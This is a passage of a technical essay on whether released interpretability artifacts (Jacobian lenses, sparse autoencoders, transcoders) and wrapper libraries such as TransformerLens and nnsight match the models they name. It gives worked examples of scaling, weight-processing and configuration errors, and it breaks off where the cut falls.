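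Neuronpedia publishes a collection of these lenses. Its card, *jacobian lens*, names the library but not the model revisions, layers or fitting text. Individual users have published others, and the completeness of their records varies widely. anicka's *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct* covers the same model as Kameshr's lens. Festyve's *jspace-lenses* has one for a DeepSeek coding model, and solarkyle's *jspace lenses* covers four Gemma models and one Qwen model. ajaxdavis's *Alpha BLAH Jacobian Lens*, made for a chat model of about 60 million parameters, has the most complete record.

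| Publisher | Model version on the card | Fitting text on the card |
|---|---|---|
| anicka | Name only | WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles |
| Kameshr | Name, with a pointer to metadata in the file | 1,000 "diverse" prompts |
| Festyve | Name only | 40 WikiText-103 prompts |
| solarkyle | Shortened commit identifier | 75 or 100 WikiText-103 prompts |
| ajaxdavis | Full commit identifier and SHA-256 of the weights | 100 synthetic prompts, supplied with the lens and identified by a hash |

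The software for ajaxdavis's lens checks the fingerprint of the model's weights before loading the lens and won't apply it to a different checkpoint. But this check can't ensure that a user applies the right formula. This lens subtracts an average activation before multiplying by J_ℓ and adds another average activation afterwards. It also uses only derivatives at the same position, while Kameshr's formula includes later positions. Both are called Jacobian lenses, but software written for one could give wrong results with the other.

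Even the layer number can be ambiguous. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts before the conventions were right. All four gave plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. One of the conventions is that "layer ℓ" means the residual stream as it leaves that layer. Anyone who takes it to mean the stream entering the layer will apply every matrix one layer too early, without getting a shape error.

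Comparing a lens with a published one is a good test, but the results can be hard to interpret. Festyve compared lenses from an independent implementation with Neuronpedia's lens for Pythia-70M and found cosine similarities between 0.66 and 0.98, depending on the layer. The highest values are reassuring, but a value of 0.66 could come from a mistake, different fitting text or too few prompts. According to the card for *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, a planned set of lenses, estimates for early layers can remain unreliable even with 1,000 prompts.

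A reader can measure the noise in their own fit by fitting two lenses to the same model, each on a separate half of the text. If those two lenses agree at 0.95 in some layer but the published lens agrees with them at only 0.66, the gap can't be explained by the reader using too few prompts. The reader can then fit a lens to the model they suspect was used by mistake and check whether the published lens is closer to that one.

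This comparison is more informative than KL divergence for a Jacobian lens. The lens is not fitted to minimize KL divergence, so it may not beat the logit lens even on the right model. A good KL score can also be misleading. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a simplified Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across all prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic filler.

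## Do released sparse autoencoders match the models they name?

An SAE has to match its model in more ways than a lens does, and most mismatches produce plausible numbers instead of an error. Most defects that developers have recorded are in model cards, lookup lists and loading code rather than in the weights.

### What must agree with training

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

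f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are fixed offsets called biases, and the activation rule σ determines which features are active. ReLU keeps every positive score, TopK keeps the K highest, and JumpReLU keeps scores above a threshold learned separately for each feature. If four features score 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.4, ReLU keeps all four, TopK with K = 2 keeps the first two, and JumpReLU with every threshold set to 1 keeps the first three.

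Many SAEs also subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding. A publisher can fold that subtraction into the encoder bias, because

W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

The Gemma Scope files already include the subtraction of the decoder bias, so software should not subtract it again. Suppose a feature's encoder gives 8 on the activation and 5 on the decoder bias, and the feature's own bias is −1. The correct score is 8 − 5 − 1 = 2. Software that never subtracts the decoder bias gets 7, and software that subtracts it twice gets −3, which turns the feature off.

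| Setting | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Model and revision | Error if the activations have a different width, otherwise silent |
| Layer | Silent if all layers have the same width |
| Hook point | Usually silent, error if the widths differ |
| Input scaling | Silent |
| Decoder-bias subtraction | Silent |
| Activation rule | Usually silent, though a loader may stop if the file lacks a threshold it expects |
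| Threshold values | Silent |
| Treatment of the first token | Silent |
| Number precision | Often an error if the SAE and the activations use different number types, silent if the software converts them |

SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* lists the model name, hook name, input width, scaling method and bias subtraction among the settings in the saved configuration. The model revision is not a core option, but whoever trains the SAE can pass one in a dictionary of loading arguments.

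Even a complete record can be misread. As with lenses, a layer number may refer to the residual stream entering the layer or leaving it. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, the page for one Gemma Scope SAE, lists the architecture as "jumprelu" and the activation function as "relu". Both can be right, since JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold added, but someone who implemented only the ReLU would keep features active that the threshold should set to zero.

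*BatchTopK* can also cause an apparent conflict. This variant of TopK picks the highest scores across a whole batch during training, then uses a single threshold afterwards. SAELens saves such SAEs as JumpReLU, so a paper can correctly describe an SAE as BatchTopK while its configuration correctly lists JumpReLU.

The first token needs separate treatment because Lieberum and colleagues left start, end and padding tokens out of training. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi ran a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features on a chat prompt. On the first token, 5,245 features fired, compared with 56 to 155 on each of the other tokens.

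Precision matters less, but it can change which features are active. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a score of 10.02 becomes 10. If a feature's threshold is 10, rounding turns the feature off.

### How wrong scaling switches a feature off

Activations differ greatly in size between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues divided them by a fixed number during training to give them a mean squared length of 1. They then rescaled the trained SAE's parameters so that users could feed it raw activations. A user who also scales the activations applies the scaling twice.

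According to Neuronpedia, the average activation at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has a length of 149. In an invented example, a feature has an encoder direction of length 1, with a bias of −0.1 and a threshold of 0.2 in training units. The activation has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with that direction.

| Input and parameters | Encoder product | Score after bias | Threshold | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
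| Scaled input, training parameters | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Raw input, released parameters | 59.6 | 44.7 | 29.8 | 44.7 |
| Scaled input, released parameters | 0.4 | −14.5 | 29.8 | 0 |
| Raw input, training parameters | 59.6 | 59.5 | 0.2 | 59.5 |

The first two rows are correct, and their strengths differ only by the factor of 149. In the third row the feature is wrongly off, and nearly every other feature in the SAE is off too. In the last row, a feature with a cosine of only 0.01 should be off, but its score would be 1.39, far above the threshold.

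Scaling conventions also differ. Lieberum and colleagues mention another recipe that gives activations an average length of √d, where d is the number of values in an activation. For Gemma 2 2B, that average length is 48 instead of 1, so confusing the two causes a 48-fold error in scale.

SAELens has had a related bug. Version 4.0.10 corrected the function that folds scaling into an SAE so that it also rescales the decoder bias, according to Safety CLI's *Sae-lens*, a security company's copy of the library's change history. In an SAE that does not subtract this bias from its input, the old function would have left the features correct but shifted every reconstruction by the same amount, so a user who checked only which features fired would not have noticed the error. Safety CLI also records that an earlier release fixed the rescaling of activations "so normalisation works".

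### From a short name to a file

SAELens users normally request an SAE by two short names, one for the release (`gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` in SAELens's example) and one for the SAE (`layer_12/width_16k/canonical`). The library looks these up in `pretrained_saes.yaml`, a list included in the package, to find the Hub repository and folder. It then picks a loader for that publisher's format, which builds a configuration and converts the weights. If the release is not on the list, users can give the repository name and folder directly, but only if SAELens produced the file.

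A short name can therefore change meaning when the user updates SAELens, even if nothing on the Hub has changed. "Canonical" is particularly uninformative because it refers to one of several SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released for each layer and width, without giving its sparsity. Google's folder names, such as `average_l0_68`, are more specific. Researchers should record the full path. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2b · 6-res-jb* page shows one for an older SAE, ending in `gemma_2b_blocks.6.hook_resid_post_16384_anthropic_fast_lr`, which identifies the hook point, the number of features and something about the training.

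The list has needed many corrections. According to Safety CLI, version 3.14.0 fixed the paths for Gemma 2. The same version added support for Gemma 2, so the wrong paths probably reached only people who had installed unreleased code.

SAELens 4.0.8 included a fix to "use the correct layer for new gemma scope SAE sparsities", and 4.0.9 fixed a typo in the entries for layer 12. The developer named the first fix's branch `np_id_fix`, which suggests that the errors were in the identifiers linking SAEs to Neuronpedia pages. If so, SAELens loaded the right weights but sent users to the wrong layer's labels. A user looking up feature 500, for example, would have seen a clear label that belonged to an unrelated feature.

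Some errors were in the configurations. According to Safety CLI, version 4.1.1 made two functions return the same configuration for an SAE, and a later change corrected the width of the larger SAEs in Llama Scope, a collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Users would notice a wrong width if the software used it to build the arrays, but could easily miss it if it was only a description.

On 26 September 2025, SAELens version 6.12.3 fixed the conversion of older TopK SAEs produced with SAELens. Its entry in SAELens' *Releases* (2025) does not describe the error in the previous conversion. Version 6 had given each architecture its own class and options, according to the SAELens migration guide, so older configurations needed converting. If the library had loaded a TopK SAE as an ordinary ReLU SAE, it would have kept every positive score. Users can test for this by counting the active features on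 each of a few tokens, because a TopK SAE never has more than K per token.

Two weeks later, version 6.14.1 corrected tutorial notebooks that read `prepend_bos` from the wrong part of the configuration. This setting controls whether a start-of-text marker is added as the first token of each prompt.

In October 2025 the developers added "temporal" SAEs, correcting a layer number and a hook name before the release. They also compared the complete output with that of the original implementation, according to SAELens. Comparing outputs protects better than checking the configuration field by field, because it tests the name, the conversion and the arithmetic together.

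These entries show that the errors existed, but not whether they affected any published result. Readers can check a particular paper only if it gives its SAELens version.

### Model cards and transcoders

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second collection that Google's researchers released, for the newer Gemma 3 models. The model card for `gemma-scope-2-4b-it` states that its SAEs come from the chat version of the 4-billion-parameter model, but it lists `gemma-v3-270m-pt`, the smallest base model, as the source of one group.

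The second name is probably left over from another card. The sample code on the same page requests layer 12 from a group that, for the 4B model, covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, according to McDougall and colleagues, while layer 12 is in the set for the 270M model. The code should therefore fail with an error rather than load the wrong SAE. The width of the weights would show which size of model they fit, but not whether they came from the base or the chat version.

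The most troublesome descriptions concern *transcoders*. These resemble SAEs, but a transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward layer from that layer's input:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits because the direct connections between their features are linear once the attention patterns are fixed. McDougall and colleagues also trained "skip" versions, which add a term W_skip x. Software that ignored this term would still return an output of the right shape.

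In Gemma 2, one normalization step comes before each feed-forward layer and another comes after it. "Input" and "output" can therefore each refer to activations before or after a normalization step, and all of these have the same width. An early copy of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* did not specify which activations the transcoders used. After users discussed this, Google added a clarification that the input comes just after the first normalization and the output comes after the second.

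According to the clarification, the researchers also moved the first normalization's learned multipliers into the feed-forward weights before training the transcoders. If the normalized values are (1, 1) and the multipliers are 2 and 0.5, these transcoders need (1, 1) as input, but an unmodified model supplies (2, 0.5). Loading the model without any processing is usually right for SAEs, but it gives these transcoders the wrong input.

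Neuronpedia's page for one of the newer transcoders, *gemma-3-4b-it · 26-gemmascope-2-transcoder-262k*, shows "No Configuration Found", although the file path above it gives the layer, width, sparsity level and skip term.

The length of each feature's decoder direction is easy to check. In *Norms of decoder weights*, sjgerstner found that all these lengths in the Gemma Scope transcoders were within 0.00000024 of 1, and Google's staff confirmed that training enforces this. A larger deviation would mean that someone had rescaled the weights or stored them less precisely. Rounding to bfloat16, for example, would typically cause errors hundreds of times larger. The check can't show which model or layer a transcoder belongs to, because every transcoder in the collection has the same property.

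### A dispute over GPT-2 small

A public exchange shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a mismatch. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each. GPT-2's loss was 3.33 with the layer-1 SAE in place and 3.3 without it. A commenter tested layers 1 and 7 with different code. The number of active features matched Bloom's figures, but the loss was much higher, and the commenter thought a bug was equally likely on either side.

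The commenter wondered whether padding tokens had made Bloom's loss look too good, and Bloom suggested that a wrong hook point, padding or different text might explain the discrepancy. The commenter confirmed that the activations were correct and switched to Bloom's text source, but the loss at layer 1 was still very bad.

Bloom then loaded one of the commenter's own SAEs, which performed terribly. Bloom suggested that the commenter's code, unlike Bloom's, did not subtract the decoder bias before encoding. The commenter's code did subtract it, although compensating for the supposed difference gave reasonable results. Bloom then tested more of the commenter's SAEs, found that the correction helped only some of them, and withdrew the suggestion. The commenter suspected that Bloom had made a mistake when converting the files, but no one in the thread established why the correction ever helped.

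Another researcher, Logan Riggs, traced the discrepancy to passage length. Bloom had tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, the length used in training, while the commenter had used passages of any length. The commenter reproduced Bloom's results after limiting passages to 128 tokens. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so activations at later positions were probably unlike any the SAEs had trained on. The commenter's SAEs for Pythia-70M-deduped did not get worse in the same way on longer passages, perhaps because Pythia represents positions differently.

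The files and both sets of loss figures were therefore sound, and the dispute came from an unstated test condition. Two errors did exist, but neither caused the dispute. Bloom's formula for explained variance left out a step, though correcting it barely changed the results, and a bug stopped one of the advertised training techniques from working as intended. The documented history of these SAEs was briefly wrong until Bloom corrected the post, but the weights were the intended ones.

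### An acceptance test

A user can test a downloaded SAE by reproducing the publisher's figures. Three measures are standard:

- *L0* is the average number of active features per token.
- *Variance explained* is 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.
- *Loss recovered* is (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_model). L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and L_ablated is its loss with the activation removed.

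Neuronpedia publishes all three for the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares them with two invented test runs.

| Measure | Published | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, model alone | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| Loss, with SAE | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.55 |
| Loss, activation removed | 12.44 | 12.44 | 12.44 |
| Loss recovered | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| L0 | 80.47 | 81.2 | 118 |
| Variance explained | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

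The model's loss without the autoencoder is the first figure to check. If it clearly differs from the published value, the model, the text or the tokenization is wrong, and the other figures mean little. Here the loss matches the published value in both runs.

Run A passes the test. Run B fails, although its loss recovered score of 0.94 may look acceptable. Removing the activation raises the loss so much that each extra 0.1 of loss lowers the score by only about 0.01. The increase in loss is a better guide, and in run B it is 0.61 instead of 0.11. One commenter on Bloom's post estimated that the difference in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B is roughly 0.3.

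The test should use the same text, passage length and treatment of special tokens as the publisher. If the first token activates 5,245 features, as it did for ShayanShamsi, and the other tokens average 80.47, including the first token would raise L0 to about 121 in passages of 128 tokens, but only to about 86 in passages of 1,024. An excess that shrinks as passages get longer therefore suggests that the first token is the cause.

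The variance explained also depends on the formula used. Leaving out x̄, as Bloom first did, made little difference for GPT-2, but I estimate from the published error and activation length that it would raise this SAE's figure from 0.75 to about 0.84.

There is no universal tolerance, but repeating the test on several samples of text shows how much the results vary by chance. As with a lens, the user should also try a deliberate mismatch, such as a neighbouring layer or a similar model, to see whether the test detects it.

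For a transcoder, the comparison is with the feed-forward layer's true output, and the reconstruction replaces that output when measuring the loss.

Some publishers give too few figures for a full test. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the layers and L0 values (91 for the smaller model and 121 for the larger) but no figures for variance or loss. It also calls the smaller model "Llama 3.1 8B", which could mean either Meta's base version or its chat version. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) fills some of these gaps by running a common set of tests on hundreds of public SAEs. Its results can serve as reference values, but any error in the loader used to produce them would affect them too.

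### What the test misses

All three measures describe the SAE as a whole, so they can't detect a change in the order of its features. If a conversion shuffled the features but kept each encoder direction with its decoder direction, L0, variance and loss would stay the same. But feature 28500 would be a different feature, and its published label would be wrong. To catch this, a user can run a few of Neuronpedia's example texts through the model and SAE and check that the same feature numbers fire with similar strength.

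Two SAEs trained with different random seeds may also score almost the same. McDougall and colleagues released extra seeds for some SAEs, so a user could load the wrong one and still pass the check. An average score can also miss damage to rare features, because a feature that fires once in a million tokens hardly affects it.

An SAE can match its published figures and still be poor. A Hub card titled *SAE*, for layer 7 of GPT-2, reports an L0 of 4,412 out of 6,144 features. An intact copy would reproduce that number, but an SAE with 72% of its features active is not sparse in any useful sense. SAEs with less extreme L0 values can also be flawed. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that when L0 is too low, an SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction. An SAE can therefore have good variance and loss figures even if some of its features do not correspond to anything separate in the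 model.

### Does a base model's SAE still describe the chat version?

A base model and its chat version have activations of the same width, so an SAE trained on one will run on the other. Many users try this because SAEs for base models are often easier to find.

ShayanShamsi tested an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B on the chat version. The SAE's published L0 was 68, but an average of 105 features fired per token on the chat version, excluding the first token. Google's staff replied that this was expected. Chat models generally have larger activations, so more features cross their thresholds.

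That explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The test used one prompt of 83 tokens, and chat text might activate more features even in the base model. ShayanShamsi counted only strengths above 1, so the true average could be higher. Lieberum and colleagues had released SAEs trained on the chat model at three layers, including the one tested, so a better match was available.

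For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained each base SAE further on conversations with the chat model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that every base SAE has such a chat version. McDougall and colleagues justify this approach by citing earlier DeepMind work, which found that moving an SAE from base to chat usually preserves its reconstruction quality and does not require replacing many features. Their evaluation does not compare the SAEs on the chat model before and after the further training, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

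A measurement from SAEBench is even harder to interpret. One of its tests suppresses features to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. SAEBench applied the layer-12 SAE from the worked example, which was trained on the base model, to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the score was only 0.08. The low score could reflect poor transfer, a poor choice of features or the difficulty of removing knowledge this way. Running the same test with an SAE trained on the chat model would help separate these explanations.

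Users can test how well a base model's SAE transfers to their own chat model by running the acceptance test on both models with the same chat text. If L0 rises in both, the text is responsible. If it rises only in the chat model, users can scale that model's activations down to the base model's average norm and test again. If L0 then returns to normal, that would support Google's explanation. If the variance explained stays low after rescaling, the chat model's activations have changed in ways that the base SAE does not capture.

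## Can a configuration file or a wrapper library change the model being studied?

The configuration and the code determine what a computer does with a model's weights. Two researchers can load the same verified weight file and still study different models, for example because one researcher's library scales attention incorrectly or adds an extra token to every prompt. Comparing hashes of the weight file can't reveal the difference, because the weights are the same.

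### Correct weights, wrong settings

In each attention head, the model computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for every token it can attend to. The usual score for a pair is q·k / √d, where d is the number of dimensions in each vector. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre, used a different formula when it trained five small and five medium versions of GPT-2 with different random seeds. It saved 610 checkpoints of each, partly for interpretability research. Early runs kept crashing because the attention scores grew too large for 16-bit numbers. The team solved this by computing the scores in 32-bit and also dividing them by the layer's number:

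score = q·k / (√d · (ℓ + 1))

Here ℓ is the layer number, counted from zero, according to a source comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py*. The weights were trained with this formula, so software that runs these models has to include the extra division.

Hugging Face's Transformers library has a GPT-2 setting, `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx`, that divides each layer's attention scores by the layer's number. For a time, the setting worked only with "eager" attention, the plain implementation. With the faster SDPA and FlashAttention implementations, the library ignored it without warning. Transformers' *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* corrected this around March 2026. The bug didn't affect the first layer, whose scores are divided by 1, but scores in the twelfth layer would have been 12 times too large. If two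 tokens should score 1 and 0, they should get 73% and 27% of the attention, but with scores of 12 and 0, the first token gets more than 99.99%.

Researchers who want to see attention weights usually need the eager implementation. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026), a study of protein models, used it because the default SDPA code returned no attention weights. Before the GPT-2 fix, a researcher could therefore have read the right attention patterns in eager mode and then measured the model's loss in SDPA mode with the wrong scaling. The commit does not report the effect on any model's predictions.

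*RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, describes another ignored setting. A training script had an option called LNS, which changes the normalization in deeper layers. The script converted the user's choice to lower case, but the code compared it with "LNS" in capitals, so the option never took effect. The original paper gives a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) of 26.73 without LNS and 25.76 with it. Anyone who used the released script unchanged would have trained the model without LNS and labeled it as the model with LNS. The agent found the error by comparing the script with an older copy of the code. Before training, it checked that the repaired option changed the model's logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. This check takes seconds and works for almost any setting.

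Position settings can also be wrong. Many models use *rotary* encoding, which turns pairs of numbers in q and k by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair i turns by base^(−2i/d) radians per token, where the configuration sets the base. Llama 2 uses a base of 10,000 and Llama 3.1 uses 500,000. Over 100 tokens, the middle pair turns by 1 radian with the first base and by 0.14 radians with the second, so loading a model with the wrong base distorts how it represents distances between tokens. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* lists a pull request that set "correct rotary base for Llama-3.1 series".

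The same list includes a user's report that TransformerLens had the layer order wrong for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The order makes no difference on shorter prompts, because both kinds of layer then cover the whole text. If the report was right, most small experiments would have been unaffected, and tests on short prompts would have missed the fault. The February 2026 release notes for Transformers, *New Model additions*, describe a fix for a similar problem, in which some models' window limits were not applied when generating text.

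Tokenizer settings change the model's input. TransformerLens used to add a start-of-text token to prompts for Bloom and Qwen models by default, which shifted every other token by one position. According to the library's release notes, versions 2.9 and 2.11 turned this off. A researcher who repeats an old experiment with a newer version therefore gives the model a different input, even if the text is identical.

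### Two ways to build a wrapper

Until version 3, TransformerLens reimplemented each model by copying the weights from Transformers into its own class, HookedTransformer, which had one general design for all supported models. Researchers could use the same hook names for every model, but the developers had to reproduce every detail of each new one. Larson calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs". The project labels such issues "implementation-inaccuracy", and the release notes for versions 2.9 and 2.10 both announce more accurate models but give no figures.

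A reimplementation can also overwrite an unusual setting with a standard one. LayerNorm, the normalization step in GPT-2, adds a small constant ε before dividing to prevent division by zero. A very large ε makes the divisor nearly independent of the activation, which effectively turns normalization off. In a comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a user shares code for loading a GPT-2 model without LayerNorm. The code sets ε again after loading because "TransformerLens overwrites eps". Without that line, the TransformerLens wrapper would restore the normalization that the model's makers had removed.

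The other approach is to attach to the original code. The nnsight library runs the Transformers version of a model and intercepts its activations, so there is no need to reimplement the model and risk introducing errors. But each family of models names its parts differently. For example, the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). Dumas' library, nnterp, adds uniform names on top of nnsight. TransformerLens 3.0 moved to a similar design in April 2026 with TransformerBridge, which uses an adapter for each architecture to connect standard hook names to the original model.

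Attached wrappers are vulnerable to changes in Transformers. In version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models began to return an activation tensor directly instead of a tuple containing one. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Old code typically used `output[0]` to extract the tensor. On the tensor itself, `output[0]` returns the activations for only the first prompt in the batch. An experiment that was supposed to edit 32 prompts would edit one, and the average effect would look about 32 times too small.

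nnterp detected the change on the day it came out, because it tests every model as it loads. It checks that activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to 1 if the user has enabled access to them, that an intervention changes the output, and that skipping layers does not let later tokens affect earlier ones. Dumas describes these as sanity checks and not guarantees, which is fair: a model with the wrong rotary base would pass all of them.

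An attached wrapper also inherits any errors in the original code. For example, Transformers' *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* describes a causal mask that used 0 for permitted positions and a very large negative number for forbidden ones. The code converted these numbers to true and false, so 0 became false. But in SDPA, false means forbidden, so the mask allowed only the positions it should have blocked.

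Adapters can still use the same hook name for different points in different models. In most models, several of TransformerLens' hooks read the residual stream before normalization. OLMo 2 applies normalization at a different point in the layer, so hooks with the same names read the stream after attention, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. Comparing one of these hooks in GPT-2 and OLMo 2 would therefore compare different stages of the computation.

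Model names can be ambiguous too. HookedTransformer accepted short aliases, and one user had to ask on the issue page what `stanford-gpt2-small-a` was. The bridge still accepts aliases but warns users to give the full Hub name.

HookedTransformer will keep working throughout the 3.x versions, and a lot of published code still depends on it. But TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that HookedTransformer's acceptance tests are out of use because of a problem in the automated test system, and that changes to it are going in "essentially untested" at that level. Anyone who needs to reproduce a HookedTransformer result exactly is probably safer pinning an older version than upgrading.

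### How weight processing changes activations

TransformerLens can also change the weights on purpose. By default, HookedTransformer rewrote them into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. The newer TransformerBridge leaves them unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. If a researcher updates only the line that loads the model, the predictions stay the same but many activations change.

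The first step is to fold the normalization weights into the next layer. For an activation x, LayerNorm computes

n = (x − mean(x)) / s

LayerNorm(x) = n ⊙ w + b

where s is the standard deviation of the entries of x (with ε added for safety), w and b are learned, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias B. As TransformerLens' explanatory notes, *further comments*, show, the two steps can be merged:

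(n ⊙ w + b)W + B = n(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

Here diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The software stores diag(w)W as the new matrix and bW + B as the new bias, and the normalization then outputs only n.

Suppose n is (1, −1), w is (3, 2), b is zero, and the next layer computes a single number using the weights 1 and 4. Before folding, the normalized activation is (3, −2) and the next layer outputs 3 − 8 = −5. After folding, the normalized activation is (1, −1) and the new weights are 3 and 8, so the output is still −5. Anyone who reads the activation between the two steps, however, gets different values before and after folding.

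The second step centres the weights that write to the residual stream. LayerNorm begins by subtracting the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of x does not affect any later layer. The software can therefore subtract the mean from each component's output. If a component writes aW + b, where a is its internal activation, centring b and each row of W centres its output for every a.

Suppose the token embedding writes (2, 0, 1, 1) and an attention layer adds (1, 1, 1, 1). The residual stream is their sum, (3, 1, 2, 2), which has a mean of 2. After processing, the embedding writes (1, −1, 0, 0), the attention layer writes (0, 0, 0, 0), and the stream is (1, −1, 0, 0). LayerNorm subtracts 2 from each entry of the original stream and 0 from each entry of the processed one, then divides both by 0.71. The result is (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) either way, so later layers receive the same input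 and the model's predictions do not change.

Now suppose a researcher has a feature that reads the first entry with a bias of −2, and turns negative results into zero.

| | Raw weights | Centred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 1, 2, 2) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Feature score | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Feature strength | 1 | 0 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) |

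The feature is active in the raw model but not in the processed one, although the two models always make the same predictions. This is why an SAE trained on raw activations can fail on processed ones.

Centring works only with LayerNorm. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 2, 2) into about (1.41, 0.47, 0.94, 0.94) but turns the centred version, (1, −1, 0, 0), into about (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0), so centring the stream would change the model's predictions. Folding can also include a centring step for the matrices that read from the stream, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* instructs users to disable this step for RMSNorm.

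The software also centres the unembedding matrix, which subtracts the average logit at each position. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, but the probabilities stay at 87%, 12% and 2% because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A researcher comparing raw logits would find a discrepancy of 3 and might suspect a bug, so comparisons after processing should use log-probabilities.

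The last default step moves the value biases. Each attention head averages value vectors from the tokens it attends to, and each value includes a fixed bias. Since the attention weights add up to 1, the bias always makes the same contribution to the output. The software sets the heads' value biases to zero and adds their total contribution to the bias of the whole attention layer.

This is harmless if nobody intervenes in the model, but it changes the effect of switching off a head. Suppose a head contributes 5 to some entry of the residual stream, of which 2 comes from its value bias. Setting the head's averaged values to zero removes 5 in the raw model but only 3 in the processed model, because the 2 now belongs to the layer. Two researchers could therefore correctly report different effects for the same head in the same model, so each would need to state which weights they used.

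The project's documentation is somewhat inconsistent about how useful centring is. The compatibility-mode guide recommends processed weights for studying the size of the residual stream, because centring gives it "a meaningful zero". The older notes express doubt that removing the extra dimension is useful ("I'm not convinced it is"), and their writer could not think of a reason to do it.

Compatibility mode can also process weights when the user did not intend it. The guide directs users to this mode for the old hook names, so a researcher might enable it only to get those names. Calling it with `no_processing=True` provides the names and keeps the raw weights. Processed weights stay in the loaded model until the user reloads it, so processing them in one notebook cell affects every measurement in between.

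### How large are the differences in practice?

Because of rounding, two correct implementations rarely agree to the last digit. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical values for the largest difference between the bridge and Hugging Face:

| Number type and attention code | Normal difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager | Below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, SDPA | Below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager | Below 0.01 |

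In the first row, the guide treats a difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. The limit for bfloat16 is 200 times the normal 32-bit difference, so a small but real error could easily go unnoticed in a bfloat16 comparison.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding. In each layer of Mixtral, a router scores eight experts and sends the token to the top two. If the second and third scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding difference can select another expert, whose output is quite different. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in a half-precision test of Mixtral, the errors in HookedTransformer's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests skipping weight processing or using a more precise number type. An error of that size would rarely change the top prediction, but it could matter in a study of the router.

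Hardware and library versions can have much larger effects. mistovek016, in *[Bug Report] Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, describes a Qwen model that produced gibberish, mostly in Chinese, on a MacBook's graphics processor but worked normally on a cloud GPU. The fault could be in TransformerLens, in PyTorch or in how they interact. In *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, another user found that upgrading Transformers made a fine-tuned GPT-2 model perform much worse. A commenter suggested restoring the attention-mask code from version 4.50.0 but had not confirmed that this worked.

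### An audit that almost passed three broken models

Comparing a wrapper with the original model can't reveal an error in the original. To find one, a researcher needs to check a property that every correct model must have. In all models that predict text from left to right, changing a later token must not affect the activations at earlier positions. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) used this property in *The Mask Is Not the Model*.

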